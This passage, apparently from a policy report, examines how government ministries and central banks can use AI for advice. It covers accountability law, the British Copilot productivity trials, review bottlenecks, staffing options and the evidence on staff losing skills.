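English courts have accepted since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) that officials may use a minister's powers in her name, partly because she answers to parliament for what they do. An AI system is not an official, so a ministry would be unwise to assume that this principle covers it. However, legislation can authorise automated decisions, and an AI system that only prepares advice is not making the decision.

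Advice can be hard to distinguish from a decision, though. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German agency's calculation of a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant credit. The ruling interprets data protection law, so it does not apply to policy decisions such as setting interest rates. But the same test is useful for policy advice, because it depends on how much the advice determined the decision and not on who signed it.

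The duty to give reasons creates a different risk. American courts judge a federal agency by the reasons in the record it compiled when it acted, not by better ones it thinks of later. A language model can write a persuasive justification for almost any decision within seconds. Caputo calls such justifications "hallucinated rationales" when they don't reflect what drove the output, and he recommends testing both the citations and the stated reasons. Officials can avoid part of the problem by writing down their own reasons first and using AI only to improve the wording.

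A court will rarely review a note on inflation. The governor is more likely to have to defend it before a parliamentary committee, which can ask any question but may have few economists to help it judge her answers.

### Whether AI could make institutions easier to scrutinise

Caputo thinks AI could help such a committee. He says governments need experts to deal with complex problems, but the experts' work is too complex for courts, legislators and the public to follow. Overseers then check whether the agency followed the right procedure, because they can't judge the substance. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court, who once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

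AI could make agency records easier to understand. A legislator's staff could ask a language model to find the assumptions on which a 1,000-page record depends, or to explain what the agency would have concluded under a different assumption. Caputo also proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they rely on for regulations or individual rulings. It would record the system's purpose, data, test results, changes and responsible officials. If independent auditors confirmed that the agency had tested the system properly, courts would presume that the technical part of the agency's work was reasonable. Challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw. A central bank could use both the dossier, to describe the system, and a file note, to describe the individual decision.

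Language models can already summarise long documents and link each claim to its source. But Caputo acknowledges that an agency running the chatbot that explains its own proposal could make the proposal look better than it is. He suggests legal requirements to present credible alternatives, with outside reviewers sampling the chatbot's answers.

He is more cautious about choices between values, such as how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation. He thinks AI should set out the options and who would gain or lose from each, and leave these choices to people. Otherwise officials could present a political choice as a technical result and blame the machine when the public objects. This would be the reverse of Elish's problem, because the people in control would escape the blame.

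Caputo's proposal depends on checking becoming cheaper relative to the work being checked, and nobody has yet tried the proposal at scale. He concedes that if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, the dossier will only add paperwork.

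## Staffing: which work moves to AI and what people then do

Institutions adopt AI partly to save staff time, but reviewing AI advice and recording it also take staff time. The number of staff an institution needs therefore depends on how much work AI takes over and how much new work it creates.

### Copilots that assist and agents that replace

*Artificial intelligence and human capital*, a BIS bulletin by Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues (2025), describes two ways AI could change a central bank's workforce. In the copilot scenario, staff use language-model assistants to summarise, draft, write code or analyse data. An economist still produces the forecast, but faster. In the agent scenario, AI takes over whole tasks with little supervision. An agent might gather data, produce a forecast and update it whenever new figures arrive. The bank would then need fewer people for those tasks and more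 people to supervise and maintain the agents.

One scenario can gradually become the other. A copilot that helps an employee verify the bank's transactions becomes an agent once it verifies them without her.

Danielsson predicted in 2023 that central banks would first use AI alongside their staff to work through a large backlog, without changing staff numbers. Later, they would come to value the savings from replacing employees. He expected AI to take over routine work done by people with bachelor's or master's degrees first, and thought the AI of 2023 was already good enough for most of it.

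The evidence from 2026 fits the copilot scenario much better. The Federal Reserve's common platform is a tool for its employees, and most of the Irish departments' rules assume that a person writes the document. Dunn reports that text from a language model has entered a British act of parliament, but people still had to pass the act. Agents are at an earlier stage. In January 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced an optional AI assistant for job seekers as part of a plan to use agents in national services, with a pilot to begin later that year. The assistant would advise the public, which is a very different job from a policy analyst's.

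AI agents have changed faster than staffing has. When Bell and colleagues wrote in April 2025, agents were still in testing and had mixed results booking flights. Since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, limited ability has been a weaker explanation for the slow adoption of agents. Institutions also have to decide which confidential systems an agent may enter and who answers for its mistakes.

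The second half of Danielsson's prediction has not yet come true on any scale that these sources record. It could start without an announcement, because an institution can replace people with AI by leaving vacancies unfilled, without dismissing anyone.

### Time saved in the British trials

From 30 September to 31 December 2024, twelve British public bodies gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The Government Digital Service reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

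This figure comes from users' own estimates. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey by choosing a range for the time they saved, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range and counted the highest one as 60 minutes. People who liked the tool may well have been more likely to answer, which would make the figure too high. If the other licence holders had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 would be about nine minutes, but that is too low because around 80% of licence holders were active users.

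A ministerial statement (UK Parliament, 2025) described the methodology as "robust". The Government Digital Service was more careful and advised readers to consider the self-reported savings alongside research on how reliable such figures are.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, examined its own 1,000 licences more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It asked staff to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department analysed 300 diaries covering 1,424 tasks. Volunteers for the pilot wrote 82% of the diaries.

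The evaluators then corrected for work that Copilot had created. If someone didn't use the output, or did the task only because she had Copilot, they counted the time she spent as a loss. The average saving on drafting documents fell only slightly, from 1.5 hours per task to 1.3. But the saving on research summaries halved, from 1.6 hours to 0.8, the saving on brainstorming fell from 2.1 hours to 0.5, and the saving on presentations disappeared.

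The correction undervalues new tasks, some of which may have been worth doing. An official benefits, for example, from a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have recorded. But the correction is right for staffing decisions, because a ministry can't cut a post because of time saved on work it never used to do.

### Whether the work got better or more plentiful

The Department for Business and Trade also observed six staff with Copilot and five without it doing short tasks. An analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

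| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with and without | Quality with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 and 2.5 | 4 and 3 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 and 4 | 4.7 and 3.5 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 and 5 | 1 and 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 and 2.7 | 1.5 and 2.7 |

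With eleven people spread over four tasks, each average depends on very few people, and one slow reader could account for much of the difference in summarising. The results are still a reason to be cautious about the diaries. Even after the correction, the time staff reported saving with Copilot was 0.6 hours on an average data task, but in the observed sessions Copilot users were slower and less accurate at this work. They finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner, which would count as a success in a survey that measured only time, but the slides were much worse.

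The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and the colleagues without Copilot it interviewed had noticed no improvement. It had not set out to measure productivity, however, so it could have missed a gain. Some users said they spent the time on strategy and policy, and others on training or a lunchtime walk, so not all of the time saved went into more work.

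A later evaluation, *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026), reported a slightly lower average saving of 19 minutes a day for staff at the Department for Work and Pensions. The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025 with 3,549 people in central office roles, and 73% reported better work. The department also took part in the cross-government trial, so the two results are not fully independent.

All these trials tested Copilot as it was in late 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably do better, especially at data analysis. Judgement about context may be harder to improve. In the Department for Business and Trade, staff in legal and policy roles found Copilot less suitable than staff in human resources or communications did. Policy teams, who write advice for ministers, said in the cross-government trial that it struggled with nuance and conflicting sources.

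Even at face value, the savings are modest. Saving 26 minutes a day frees about 6% of a 37-hour week. If a ministry could turn all of that time into other useful work, 100 people would do the work of about 106. In practice, a few minutes from each of 100 people are much harder to use than six people's full working weeks.

### When analysts write faster than reviewers can read

Faster drafting is of little use if the drafts wait for somebody to check them. Suppose a ministry has ten analysts who each write two notes a week. With an AI assistant, each writes four, so the total rises from 20 to 40. The ministry's five reviewers can each read five notes a week properly, or 25 in all. Before AI they had time to spare, but now 15 notes a week are left over. After ten weeks, 150 notes are waiting, which would take the reviewers six weeks to read.

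The number of properly reviewed notes is whichever is smaller, the number the analysts write or the number the reviewers can read. With A analysts and R reviewers, it is

min(4A, 5R).

Here that is min(40, 25) = 25. The analysts have doubled their output, but the ministry has gained only five reviewed notes a week.

The institution can respond by writing fewer notes, adding reviewers, reviewing only a selection or approving some notes unread. To compare these options, we assume that one note in ten contains a serious error, with or without AI, and that a proper reading catches 60% of the faulty notes. We also assume that the 25 notes that reviewers judge riskiest include 80% of the faulty ones.

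| Response | Notes issued per week | Faulty notes that get through | Share of issued notes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: review all 20 | 20 | 0.8 | 4% |
| Write only 25 and review them all | 25 | 1.0 | 4% |
| Add three reviewers and review all 40 | 40 | 1.6 | 4% |
| Review the 25 riskiest and mark the rest as unreviewed | 40 | 2.1 | 5.2% |
| Review 25 at random and approve 15 unread | 40 | 2.5 | 6.3% |

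Writing fewer notes than AI allows frees more than a third of the analysts' time, which they could use to trace sources and telephone people who know the subject. If this reduced the share of faulty drafts from 10% to 6%, only 0.6 faulty notes a week would get through. The ministry would issue more notes than before AI and make fewer mistakes. But somebody has to refuse requests for notes, and a minister who knows that a draft takes an hour may not accept the refusal.

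More reviewers make sense if the minister will use all 40 notes. But if she has time to read only 20, the ministry has paid for three reviewers and the remaining notes wait for her instead of for review.

Selective review works only as well as reviewers can predict which notes contain errors. If they chose no better than at random, 2.5 faulty notes would get through, the same number as with unread approval. But unlike with unread approval, the minister would know which 15 notes nobody had checked and could ask for a review before relying on one.

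If managers keep the deadlines and change nothing else, reviewers will probably approve notes unread, because nobody has to decide that they should. Reviewers may instead skim every note, giving each about five-eighths of the time it needs. If they caught proportionally fewer errors, the result would again be 2.5 faulty notes.

AI can also change how long a review takes. In diaries the Department for Business and Trade collected, staff spent less time checking in 51% of the cases where Copilot helped write an email, but more time in 30% of the cases involving presentations. Less checking could mean that the emails were better or that people trusted them more, and the diaries don't show which.

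Agents would make the imbalance much larger. If they wrote 400 notes a week, the ministry would need 80 reviewers to read them all. It would not hire that many, so it would realistically have to limit the number of notes or review only a selection.

### Four staffing designs

An institution can change who does the work as well as how much there is. The British trials tested a tool, not ways of organising staff, so the case for each design below depends on the arithmetic above and on what is known about reviewers.

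**Employing fewer junior analysts** saves money soonest. Seven analysts could write 28 notes a week, still more than the five reviewers can read, so the ministry could cut three posts without reducing the number of notes reviewed. But it could then no longer use those three people to improve the drafts, and it would have fewer people to promote when a reviewer leaves.

**Specialists as reviewers.** If two of the ten analysts become reviewers, the other eight write 32 notes a week, and the seven reviewers can read up to 35. The ministry then gets 32 reviewed notes a week instead of 25, with no new posts. Bell and colleagues expect a similar shift in the agent scenario, where staff would spend more of their work supervising.

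The calculation assumes that the two new reviewers are as good as the old ones. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that reviewers who know less than the AI tend to make its answers worse, and an analyst who has spent a year editing AI drafts may not know enough to correct them. A senior economist who reviews all week also has no time to make her own forecast, which is one of the best things she could compare the AI's with.

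**A separate validation team** tests the AI systems themselves and looks for errors that recur across many notes. It doesn't report to the people who need the next note cleared by a deadline, so it has less reason to overlook problems. Its work also benefits every team that uses the same tool. Bell and colleagues expect central banks to need more data engineers, machine-learning engineers and AI ethics officers, particularly if they use agents. An agent may not recover from a badly formatted file or a broken link, which a person using a copilot would often notice.

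The team may be hard to recruit. Bell and colleagues report a May 2024 survey of 52 central banks in which almost 90% said recruitment had become more difficult over the previous five years, with AI and data science among the hardest fields. Legal or regulatory limits on recruitment affected 58%. Some banks can hire only people who have passed a civil service examination, and 43% have citizenship requirements. Contractors can fill short-term gaps, but Bell and colleagues warn of problems with continuity and information security. Contractors who leave also take with them what they have learned about the system's errors.

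Tennison noted that public bodies often lack test questions and good answers, so specialists would also have to write these. A validation team can measure how often an AI tool misquotes a source, but it will seldom know whether a wage forecast is plausible, so it can't replace reviewers who know the subject.

A small team of economists could work without AI and write their own assessment of the most important questions, such as the next interest-rate decision, before they see any AI-assisted note. They would do this to keep a second opinion whose errors differ from the AI's, much as the ECB compares its inflation model with the staff's projection.

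This duplicates work on purpose. If four out of 100 economists do it, it takes 4% of the economists' time, which is a lot for routine notes but little for a decision that affects every borrower in the country. The team would also be slower than the AI, and its assessment could be worse, so the bank should score both sets of assessments over time. To avoid using AI, including the summaries in search engines, the team would have to work from original data, published papers and its own interviews.

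These designs can be combined. A ministry that produces many routine notes probably gains most from moving some analysts into review and limiting the number of notes. A separate validation team is worthwhile once many teams depend on the same tool. The team without AI suits a central bank better than most ministries, because the bank answers the same critical question several times a year and can compare that team's assessment with the AI-assisted one each time.

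### The dispute over civil service numbers in Britain

Britain is debating how far to cut its civil service, and AI has become part of the argument. De Minckwitz, a former government adviser, writes in the opinion piece *Can AI do it better?* that the service grew from 384,000 people in June 2016 to 514,000 in December 2024. He attributes much of the growth to Brexit and Covid-19.

The Conservatives want to reverse the growth of the civil service. Mel Stride, the shadow chancellor, called for this at his party's conference in October 2025, according to the Institute for Government. In November 2026 Gareth Davies, a shadow Treasury minister, said that returning the civil service to its size of a decade ago would save £9.6 billion. Head Topics reported his remarks under the headline *Cabinet Secretary Demands Civil Service Cut Back to 2016 Size*, which wrongly attributes the demand to the cabinet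 secretary.

By de Minckwitz's figures, returning to 2016 staffing levels would mean cutting a quarter of all posts. The time saved in the Copilot trials would cover about 6% of posts, even if every minute were real and usable. AI as the government has tested it therefore can't justify a cut of this size. The Conservatives also argue that the service has grown too large for the work it should be doing. Productivity trials can't settle that argument, because it is a political judgement about the role of the state.

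There is a serious argument for setting a target before the evidence is complete. De Minckwitz writes that officials found it easier to justify spending on new people than on new systems, and that promotion depended on how many people someone managed. These incentives give managers little reason to cut posts when AI saves time. The Department for Business and Trade did not find higher productivity, which is consistent with this. Outside pressure, such as a target, might force managers to use the time.

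But a headcount target doesn't determine which posts go, and an even cut can reduce output by removing staff whose capacity limits it. If the ministry with ten analysts and five reviewers loses a fifth of each, eight analysts write 32 notes but four reviewers read only 20, the same number as before AI. Cutting all three posts from the analysts would have kept the number of reviewed notes at 25.

Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and head of the civil service, also wants substantial change and set out her plans in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026), a lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November 2026. She said that AI could reduce bureaucracy and leave officials more time for creativity, contact with people and decisions, according to UA.News' *Antonia Romeo announces changes to UK civil service performance assessment*, which relays the Guardian's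 report. Head Topics, previewing the lecture, reported that she considers AI essential for maintaining services on tight budgets but wants officials to remain able to explain how and why they make decisions.

Romeo is also leading a review of how the civil service is organised, which will cover how departments are structured, the effects of AI and moving work to the regions. UA.News says the review will take place in the spring. That means spring 2027, because the lecture was in November, so there are no findings yet. A spokesperson said that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, supports her vision.

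The government and the opposition therefore agree more than they appear to about shrinking the civil service. Dunton (2026) reported in *Romeo* in August that measures in the government's own policy paper were expected to make the civil service "smaller and more strategic". The two sides disagree about how large the cuts should be and whether a review should come first.

Civil servants' representatives want investment and consultation before any cuts. The FDA, a union for senior officials and managers, worked with the Fabian Society, a left-leaning think tank, on a report that draws on a survey of 2,067 civil servants. According to the FDA's *Back civil servants to ‘rewire Whitehall’, report urges*, 72% of respondents had used AI to improve how their team works or would like to. Only 29% said anyone had consulted them about AI at work, and 66% wanted more say in how their organisation adopts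 it. Almost half were at least moderately concerned about its use. Sasjkia Otto of the Fabian Society warned ministers against copying an American approach of "cuts now and questions later".

The survey is good evidence that many officials don't oppose AI, though the people a union surveys may not be typical of the whole service. It is much weaker evidence that AI is safe. Only 3% gave examples of something that had gone wrong, while 56% described things that might, and the Fabian Society concluded that the worries came more from poor communication than from actual harm. But people often fail to notice AI's errors. In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, 43% of respondents said they had not come across any false or misleading information, but they may have missed some.

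Two of the FDA's proposals would affect staffing directly. It wants officials to get at least 2.5% of their working time for training, or about 55 minutes in a 37-hour week. That is less than half the time Copilot users reported saving, which was 26 minutes a day. It also wants departments to keep and reinvest what they save through AI. This would give managers a reason to report savings they might otherwise hide, but it would delay any benefit to the Treasury, and a department could spend the money on posts it doesn't need.

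Earlier in 2026, the Institute for Government complained that the government had still not produced its promised plan for the future workforce, so major decisions on people and skills were going ahead without one. After the lecture, it called for urgent reform in *Antonia Romeo now needs reforms to match her rhetoric*. Romeo's review could supply some of the missing evidence by giving AI to randomly chosen policy teams and comparing their hours worked, notes properly reviewed and errors found later with those of the other teams.

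## The skills needed to supervise AI, and how institutions keep them

A ministry gains little by moving two analysts into review if they can't tell a good note from a bad one. Telling them apart takes several skills that don't come with a new job title, and a person can have some of them without the others.

### Four skills, one note

Noticing some errors in AI advice takes subject knowledge. Suppose a language model drafts a note for a central bank arguing that wage pressure is easing. The note gives April as the start of a pay rise for nurses that actually starts in September. An economist who follows public-sector pay would notice the error, but most other readers would not.

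The note also says that wage growth "slowed" from 4.1% to 3.9%. The survey behind these figures has a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, so wage growth may not have slowed. To see this, the analyst needs statistical judgement, a sense of which conclusions a number can support.

According to the note, there is no sign of new wage claims. But the bank's search tool covers documents only up to June, and unions made most of their claims in July. An analyst who knows how the system fails will realise that the tool could not have found the July claims.

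Even if she spots all three problems, she still has to object to a note that the chief economist has already told colleagues he likes. That takes readiness to challenge, which depends only partly on character. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI output quickly.

Subject knowledge can prevent harm. An interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study described a social worker who used Copilot to summarise an assessment and found "something completely different" in the summary. The interviewee said that if the social worker hadn't read it, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan.

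But subject knowledge alone is not enough. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. Tutors and online participants who saw no AI suggestions did about equally well on these questions, and better than those who saw them. The tutors' experience therefore helped them resist bad advice, but only somewhat.

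### What it takes to "speak" AI

Danielsson wrote in 2023 that most central bankers may not become AI experts but will probably need to "speak" AI, meaning that they should be familiar with it and comfortable taking guidance from AI engines and managing them.

A person who uses a chatbot every day becomes familiar with it but learns only from the mistakes she notices, so her familiarity can mislead her. Comfort with AI is not a skill and may even be a bad sign, since Shaw and Nave's participants gained confidence from wrong AI answers as well as right ones. An official should be as comfortable rejecting the AI's guidance as following it.

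Managing AI is the demanding part, because the official has to set the task and its limits, decide what to check, and know when to stop using the system. A governor needs to know that a random forest model learned from past years and may fail when firms start setting prices differently, but she doesn't need to know how it splits its data. A practical test of whether she understands AI is to ask her, before she reads a note, where the tool is most likely to have gone wrong.

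The comparison with a language also leaves out subject knowledge. A person can speak fluent French and still miss a mistake in a French paper on inflation. Bell and colleagues expect that if central banks adopt agents, the AI engineers who build them will need a deeper knowledge of the bank's objectives, rules and policies.

### What each role requires

People in different jobs need these skills in different proportions. The tests below are suggestions, and an institution would have to try them out before using them to judge anyone.

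| Role | What the person needs to be able to do | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the institution | Say what a recommendation depends on, ask who checked it, and reject it when the answer is poor | In a mock parliamentary hearing, she defends a recent decision without citing the AI system as a reason |
| Manager | Choose which notes need close review, allow enough time for it, and support staff who object | From 50 old notes, he picks ten for review, and they include most of those that later proved faulty |
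| Analyst | Do the task without AI well enough to notice wrong answers, and trace claims to their sources | She finds most of the errors planted in an AI-drafted note on her subject and leaves the sound passages alone |
| Independent validator | Measure how often a system fails, find errors that recur, and know when a sample is too small | Given 200 outputs with a hidden recurring fault, he identifies it and estimates its frequency with a margin of error |

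The head of the institution needs the least technical knowledge but must be the most willing to challenge the AI, because few people will correct her if she accepts bad advice. The validator can know less about the subject if a specialist helps him write the test questions.

### The succession problem

Today's senior economists learned to judge forecasts partly by producing them, often badly at first. If AI produces the forecasts, the next generation may never get that practice. The argument rests on four premises:

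- Institutions will still need expert reviewers in ten or fifteen years.
- Today's reviewers gained their judgement from junior work.
- AI is taking over that work.
- Nothing else teaches the same judgement.

Institutions may need fewer expert reviewers as AI improves, but they will need some. If AI becomes right 99% of the time on a routine forecast, even a good reviewer may do more harm than good. However, people who know the subject have to establish that the AI is that accurate, and institutions will still need them in crises.

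Only some of the work that senior economists did as juniors built their judgement. Copying figures into charts teaches a junior economist very little, and she can safely leave it to AI. She probably learns more from deciding which figures matter and having a senior colleague explain her mistakes.

It is hard to tell from staff numbers whether AI is taking away the work that trains junior analysts, because institutions have mostly kept these analysts and given them AI assistants. An analyst can keep her job and still lose the practice if the model writes every first draft. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the available data on AI adoption mostly capture how people use the skills they already have, and much less whether they form new ones. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

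A simple calculation shows why an institution could notice the problem too late. Suppose a central bank hires h junior economists a year, a share q of them become good reviewers, and each stays a reviewer for T years. In the long run, the number of reviewers is

R = hqT.

The bank hires eight people a year, a quarter of them become reviewers, and reviewers stay in the role for ten years, so it has 8 × 0.25 × 10 = 20 reviewers. It will end up with ten if it halves its hiring, or if it still hires eight people a year but only one in eight learns enough to become a reviewer. If that training takes eight years, the bank will still have 20 reviewers for the first eight years. It will then lose about one a year at first, and new hires will need another eight years to replace them.

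The fourth premise is the weakest, because people might also learn by reviewing AI drafts or from an AI tutor.

### Learning by reviewing or with an AI tutor

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. This group was not significantly faster, and it scored 17% lower on a quiz that everyone took afterwards without AI. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without the assistant learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

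How people used the assistant may matter a great deal. InfoQ (2026) summarises the results a little too simply, as 65% or higher for programmers who asked conceptual questions and below 40% for those who let the AI write the code. The highest average, 86%, came from people who had the AI generate code and then worked to understand it. That result supports the idea that people can learn by reviewing, but only 26 people had the assistant, spread across six patterns of use. They also chose their own approach, so the best learners may simply have had better habits.

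*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty with a larger set of experiments, three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the second trial, participants practised fraction problems for a few minutes, some with an AI assistant, and then attempted three more without it. Those given the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. The first trial found a larger gap, but its rules for excluding participants may have kept weaker participants in the AI group.

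| How participants in the second trial practised | Number of people | Final problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 37 | 89% |
| Had no access to AI | 277 | 77% |

The randomised comparison, which showed a gap of six percentage points, is more reliable than the comparison between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. Those who asked for hints could have been more able or more motivated in some way that the short pretest missed, so their better results do not establish that asking for answers is harmful. Such a difference probably explains why the people who ignored the assistant did much better than the control group, although neither group practised with AI.

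AI tutors designed to teach may do less harm to learning than unrestricted AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their performance in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered their results in an exam without it by 17%. Liu and colleagues note that a tutor version that guided students through the problems partly reduced this harm, but it may still be no better than practising without AI.

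*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also suggests that effort matters more than how often people use AI. In its logic-puzzle experiment, people who did more of the work themselves improved more. How often they asked for help was unrelated to their improvement, after accounting for effort and initial ability.

We can't infer much about policy analysis from the size of these effects, because learners can check answers about fractions and code at once, the experiments with adults were short, and Liu and colleagues paid people the same however well they did. An economist's career depends on learning her subject, so she may resist copying the AI's answers. But if she copies a poor argument about inflation, nobody may ever tell her that it was poor. Policy analysts, like the people in these experiments, still get less practice when AI does the thinking for them.

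A junior analyst could write her own outline before asking the AI for one, then discuss the differences with a senior colleague. Reviewing notes can also teach her, if somebody tells her what she missed. Old notes are more useful than new ones because colleagues already know what was wrong with them.

### Whether experienced specialists lose their skills

People who already have the skills could lose them too. The best-known evidence comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 and used it only on some days.

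The researchers compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the system arrived and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 examinations, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

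The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which could lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, as Zhou points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), they did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how much doctors find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

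A newer trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
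|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start. But three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

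Pedersen and colleagues suggest one way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once people stop using AI. A policy analyst who uses an assistant every day is more like the Polish doctors. If the loss is temporary, she could recover her skills during a few months without AI, but that wouldn't help her catch errors in the meantime.

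The medical evidence on beginners is more encouraging, though weak. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

All of this evidence concerns a visual skill. The doctor watches a moving image while the system marks possible growths, so she may search the image less herself. An economist judging a forecast relies more on memory and argument, which may decline more slowly or not at all. But a similar decline in policy work could go unnoticed, because most ministries have no measure comparable to the number of growths a doctor finds, which hospitals can count.

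### Practice without AI, rotations and planted errors

The Polish study gives reason to doubt that regular practice without AI is enough to prevent skill loss. After the system arrived, the doctors still performed almost half of their examinations without it (648 out of 1,382), but their detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, working without AI part of the time did not prevent it.

Those examinations gave the doctors little feedback on what they had missed, which an exercise can provide. A central bank could give its economists the data available at some past date, without naming the country, and ask for a forecast. The economists would then compare their forecasts with what happened. Half a day of this every quarter would take about 1% of an economist's working time.

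Rotations can build subject knowledge that no model has. A junior economist might spend six months interviewing firms for a regional office, or join a team that works without AI. She would also learn whom to call later. But each move takes time, and someone who changes post every year may never learn any subject well enough to review advice on it. None of the studies above tested rotations, so the case for them rests on what reviewers need to know.

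An institution can measure how well reviewers spot mistakes by planting errors in AI-drafted notes, just as it can test economists by altering past forecasts. This can also train reviewers if somebody shows them what they missed. It has to leave some notes unchanged, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

Results for one person are imprecise. A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 planted errors has caught 70%, but her true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. If ten similar reviewers together find 140 of 200, the range for the group is roughly 63% to 76%. The results are therefore more useful for improving a team's methods than for ranking its members.

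The exercise can also overstate how well reviewers catch errors. If half of the test notes contain errors but only one in ten real notes does, reviewers will probably be more alert during the test. Mixing a few planted errors into ordinary work is more realistic but less safe than using copies of old notes, because a planted error could reach a minister. To prevent that, the institution would need to record every planted error and have somebody remove them before the notes go out.

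### Whether training improves reliance

Evidence that formal training helps people rely on AI appropriately is limited. The studies that Green and the European Data Protection Supervisor cite have mixed results, and the encouraging result comes from training in which people experienced a system's failures. This result suggests that courses should show staff real errors from the tools they use, but it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it extends to policy notes.

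Evaluators can also mistake a greater willingness to accept advice for better judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested ways of presenting AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Showing more detailed advice with explanations raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9% of cases, still below the 75% that someone would have scored by accepting everything. People had only become more willing to accept the advice and were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Across the experiment, they rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice.

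Training courses could produce the opposite illusion. Suppose two courses each raise the share of wrong advice that staff reject from 40% to 60%, and that staff always find the right answer when they reject wrong advice.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Final accuracy if the AI is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 28% | 64% |
| After a course that makes staff more suspicious | 60% | 48% | 54% |
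| After a course that teaches them to recognise errors | 60% | 15% | 79% |

An institution that counted only the errors caught would rate the two training courses equally, although one of them makes decisions worse. It should measure how often staff reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, both before and after training, ideally with a comparison group that takes the course later.

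Many institutions are still at an earlier stage. Bell and colleagues report that most central banks in a December 2024 survey had taken steps to raise staff awareness of AI, which is much easier than teaching people to find errors. Several of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed in Britain said council staff had no formal AI training. One described a policy on responsible use as "long winded full of IT jargon" and hard to find. Lyu and colleagues recommend training for specific roles, with clear examples of safe and unsafe use.

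Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The measures had to take account of people's knowledge and experience and how they would use the system. Unlike the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26, this duty was not limited to high-risk AI, so it also covered an analyst using AI to draft a policy note.

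In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that the Commission and the member states encourage such training. The Digital Omnibus followed in July 2026, so institutions should check the current text of Article 4 to see whether training is compulsory. Neither the original wording nor the Commission's proposal requires evidence that trained staff catch more errors. An institution could meet the original duty with a well-designed course and still not know whether its reviewers would notice that the nurses' pay rise starts in September.

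## Governance structures that protect the institution's mission

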